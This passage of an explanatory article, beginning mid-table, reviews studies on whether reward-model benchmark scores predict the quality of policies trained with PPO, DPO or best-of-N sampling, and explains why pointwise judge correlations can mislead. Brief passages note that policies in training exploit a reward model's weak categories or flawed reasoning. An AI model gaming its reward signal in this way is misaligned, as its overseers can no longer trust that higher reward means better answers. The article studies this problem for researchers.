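| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
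| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The highest-scoring reward model barely improved the policy, while one that scored 23 points lower improved it by about 6 points. Nine reward models came from the Tulu family and were trained on preference data that included the PPO prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7 percent, but the policies trained with them all finished between 59.5 and 60.7 percent.

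Five reward models did not match the policy in this way. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and two started from the Tulu policy but trained only on Skywork's preference data. The policies trained with them scored between 54.5 and 58.5 percent, below all nine others. The first RewardBench would have predicted these results even less well, because all five scored higher on it than any of the matched reward models.

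Across all 17 runs, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO result is 0.72. But three of the reward models had deliberately flipped training labels, and without them the correlation is −0.72, meaning that models with higher scores tended to do worse in PPO. For best-of-16, leaving out the same three lowers the correlation from 0.92 to 0.66. The scores distinguished these three models, which no developer would use, from the rest.

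### Why reinforcement learning is a further shift

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of responses, but reinforcement learning keeps moving the policy toward responses that score well, so the reward model may have to score responses unlike any in its training data. Best-of-16 sampling changes the distribution of responses much less, because every response still comes from the original policy.

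The Llama-based reward models fit this explanation. They were the best of the 17 at choosing among the Tulu policy's original responses, so they could judge its writing at the start, and the trouble appeared only when the policy could change.

The tests of personal criteria by Ma and colleagues show a similar contrast. With best-of-16, the reward model InternLM2 20B raised a small policy's average score from 0.136 to 0.179 on a scale from 0 to 1. With PPO, it lowered the score to 0.077. The PPO training had no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point.

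But distribution shift may not fully explain the Tulu results. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu policy share the same pretrained base and differ only in later training. One of the Llama-based reward models was also trained on the Tulu preference data, which includes the Tulu policy's own responses, yet the policy trained with it scored only 56.4 percent. Reward models slightly favor text from their own model family, so a Llama-based one might push the policy toward Llama-like text instead of better answers. The researchers did not test this explanation.

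RewardBench 2 also does not test the reverse pairing, in which a Tulu-based reward model trains a Llama policy. Without that control, the results can't rule out that Llama-based reward models are harder to use in PPO. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. Labeling responses from late in training and checking the reward models' accuracy on them would test the distribution-shift explanation more directly.

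Shang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why the same reward model can suit one policy and not another. In their simplified setting, wrong scores on responses that a policy almost never produces have a negligible effect on its training. Another policy might produce those responses often, and the errors would then affect what it learns. The guarantee of a negligible effect weakens exponentially as training continues, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a longer one.

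*RewardBench 2* recommends taking the data and training settings of a high-scoring reward model and using them to train a model from the policy's own family, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

### Evidence from other benchmarks

Liu and colleagues, who built RM-Bench, compared reward-model scores with the performance of policies trained with PPO. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07) for RM-Bench and 0.21 for the first RewardBench. They tested only four reward models. The reported p-values are consistent with 12 data points, presumably one for each reward model in each of mathematics, code and safety. Three results from one reward model are not independent, so the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, which could affect the result.

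Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge the trained policies. They had nine reward models each score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then used the scores to build preference pairs and train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes. Policies from four of the nine reward models scored slightly below the model without DPO training, though within the margin of error.

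The best predictor was pairwise accuracy on earlier human votes, with a correlation of 0.77. That correlation was the highest of many the researchers compared, and with nine reward models, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The earlier votes also came from Chatbot Arena, which would strengthen the relationship. The first RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome, but the researchers had mostly chosen reward models that did well on it, so their scores differed little.

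A reward model's accuracy in its weakest category predicted the outcome of training better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because training can exploit any weak area. Unlike the PPO results, their results show no benefit from building the reward model and the policy on the same base model. The Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B produced a policy that scored 1176, while the policy trained with the unrelated InternLM2 7B reward model scored 1204. A mismatch between base models may matter less in their DPO setup because the reward model scores only the original policy's responses.

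Ma and colleagues report rank correlations for Personalized RewardBench of 0.26 with best-of-16 and 0.37 with PPO. They call this strong evidence that the benchmark predicts results, but with six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The least accurate reward model produced the second-best results with both methods. The researchers argue that the rankings are reliable because each accuracy comes from about 1,000 pairs. More pairs make each reward model's accuracy more certain, but the correlations are still calculated from only six reward models.

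Other studies find that how well a score predicts results depends on the benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained the same Tulu policy with each of 17 reward models. Scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of the first RewardBench, explained less than 10 percent of the variation in the policies' results, while scores on the study's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60 percent. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a higher score on the first RewardBench did not necessarily lead to a better policy. Training with one 7-billion-parameter reward model mainly made the policy's answers longer.

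Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored 87.9 and 88.5 percent on the RewardBench 2 pairs. They used each one to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. When RRM-32B's verdicts were correct, its reasons didn't match a reference explanation 37 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for Qwen3-14B. They conclude that a policy can exploit a reward model's bad reasons even when its benchmark verdicts are right. However, Qwen3-14B may also have done better because it belongs to the same model family as the policy.

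### High correlation, poor choices

Developers often check AI judges differently, by comparing their scores with reference scores across many prompts. A judge can do well on this check and still be bad at choosing among answers to the same prompt. The table gives an invented example with two answers to each of three prompts.

| Prompt | True quality, answers A and B | Judge's scores, answers A and B |
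|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90, 80 | 80, 90 |
| Medium | 60, 50 | 50, 60 |
| Hard | 30, 20 | 20, 30 |

The correlation across all six answers is 0.92 because the judge correctly scores answers to the easy prompt higher than answers to the hard one. But between answers to the same prompt, it scores the worse one higher every time, so in best-of-2 sampling it would do worse than choosing at random.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a milder version of this problem with GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but the correlation among responses to the same prompt was only 0.27.

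The two kinds of agreement contribute to the overall correlation as follows:

r = r_between √(B_J B_R) + r_within √(W_J W_R)

B is the share of the variance that lies between prompts and W is the share within them, for the judge (J) and the reference (R). The within-prompt share was 26 percent for the judge and 19 percent for the reference, so the last term is 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or 0.06. The other 0.41 came from agreement about which prompts had better answers overall, which doesn't help choose among four answers to one prompt.

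Landesberg measured the practical value of the judge's choices with

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

where each term is an average reference score. If random choice averaged 0.60 and perfect choice 0.70, a recovery of 21 percent would mean an average of 0.621. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0 percent. It picked the best response 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

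Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67 percent of pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare the two responses directly, recovery on the same pairs rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad response, which made the task easier, and direct comparison did not always help in best-of-4 tests.

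RewardBench 2 largely avoids this problem because it compares responses to the same prompt. Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy on individual comparisons predicted how good the trained policy would be, while its agreement with people on the overall ranking of 20 language models was almost unrelated to the policy's quality.

### Matching the measure to the use

The best check depends on what the reward model will do:

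| Use | Most relevant measure |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N sampling | Recovery on several responses per prompt from the policy in use |
| Building pairs for DPO | Pairwise accuracy on the policy's own responses, including in the weakest category |
| Reinforcement learning | A trial run with the actual policy, after a benchmark has ruled out poor candidates |
| Comparing language models by average score | Agreement with human rankings of those models |

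A trial run costs more than a benchmark, but the existing correlations are a weak substitute because they rest on so few cases.

| Study | Use | Reward models | Starting policies | Correlation with benchmark score or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2* | Best-of-16 | 113 | 1 | 0.87 |
| *RewardBench 2* | PPO | 17 | 1 | 0.72, or −0.72 without flipped labels |
| Liu and colleagues | PPO | 4 | 1 | 0.55 |
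| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 9 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Ma and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 6 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | PPO | 6 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Shang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 13 | 4 | Below 0.4 |

Only Shang and colleagues used more than one starting policy. Their policies had between 1 and 3 billion parameters, and they chose 13 reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They used a separate reward model in place of human judgment. For some policies, the correlation between accuracy and improvement was negative. No starting policy in the table has more than 13 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether any of these correlations hold for the much larger policies that leading developers train.
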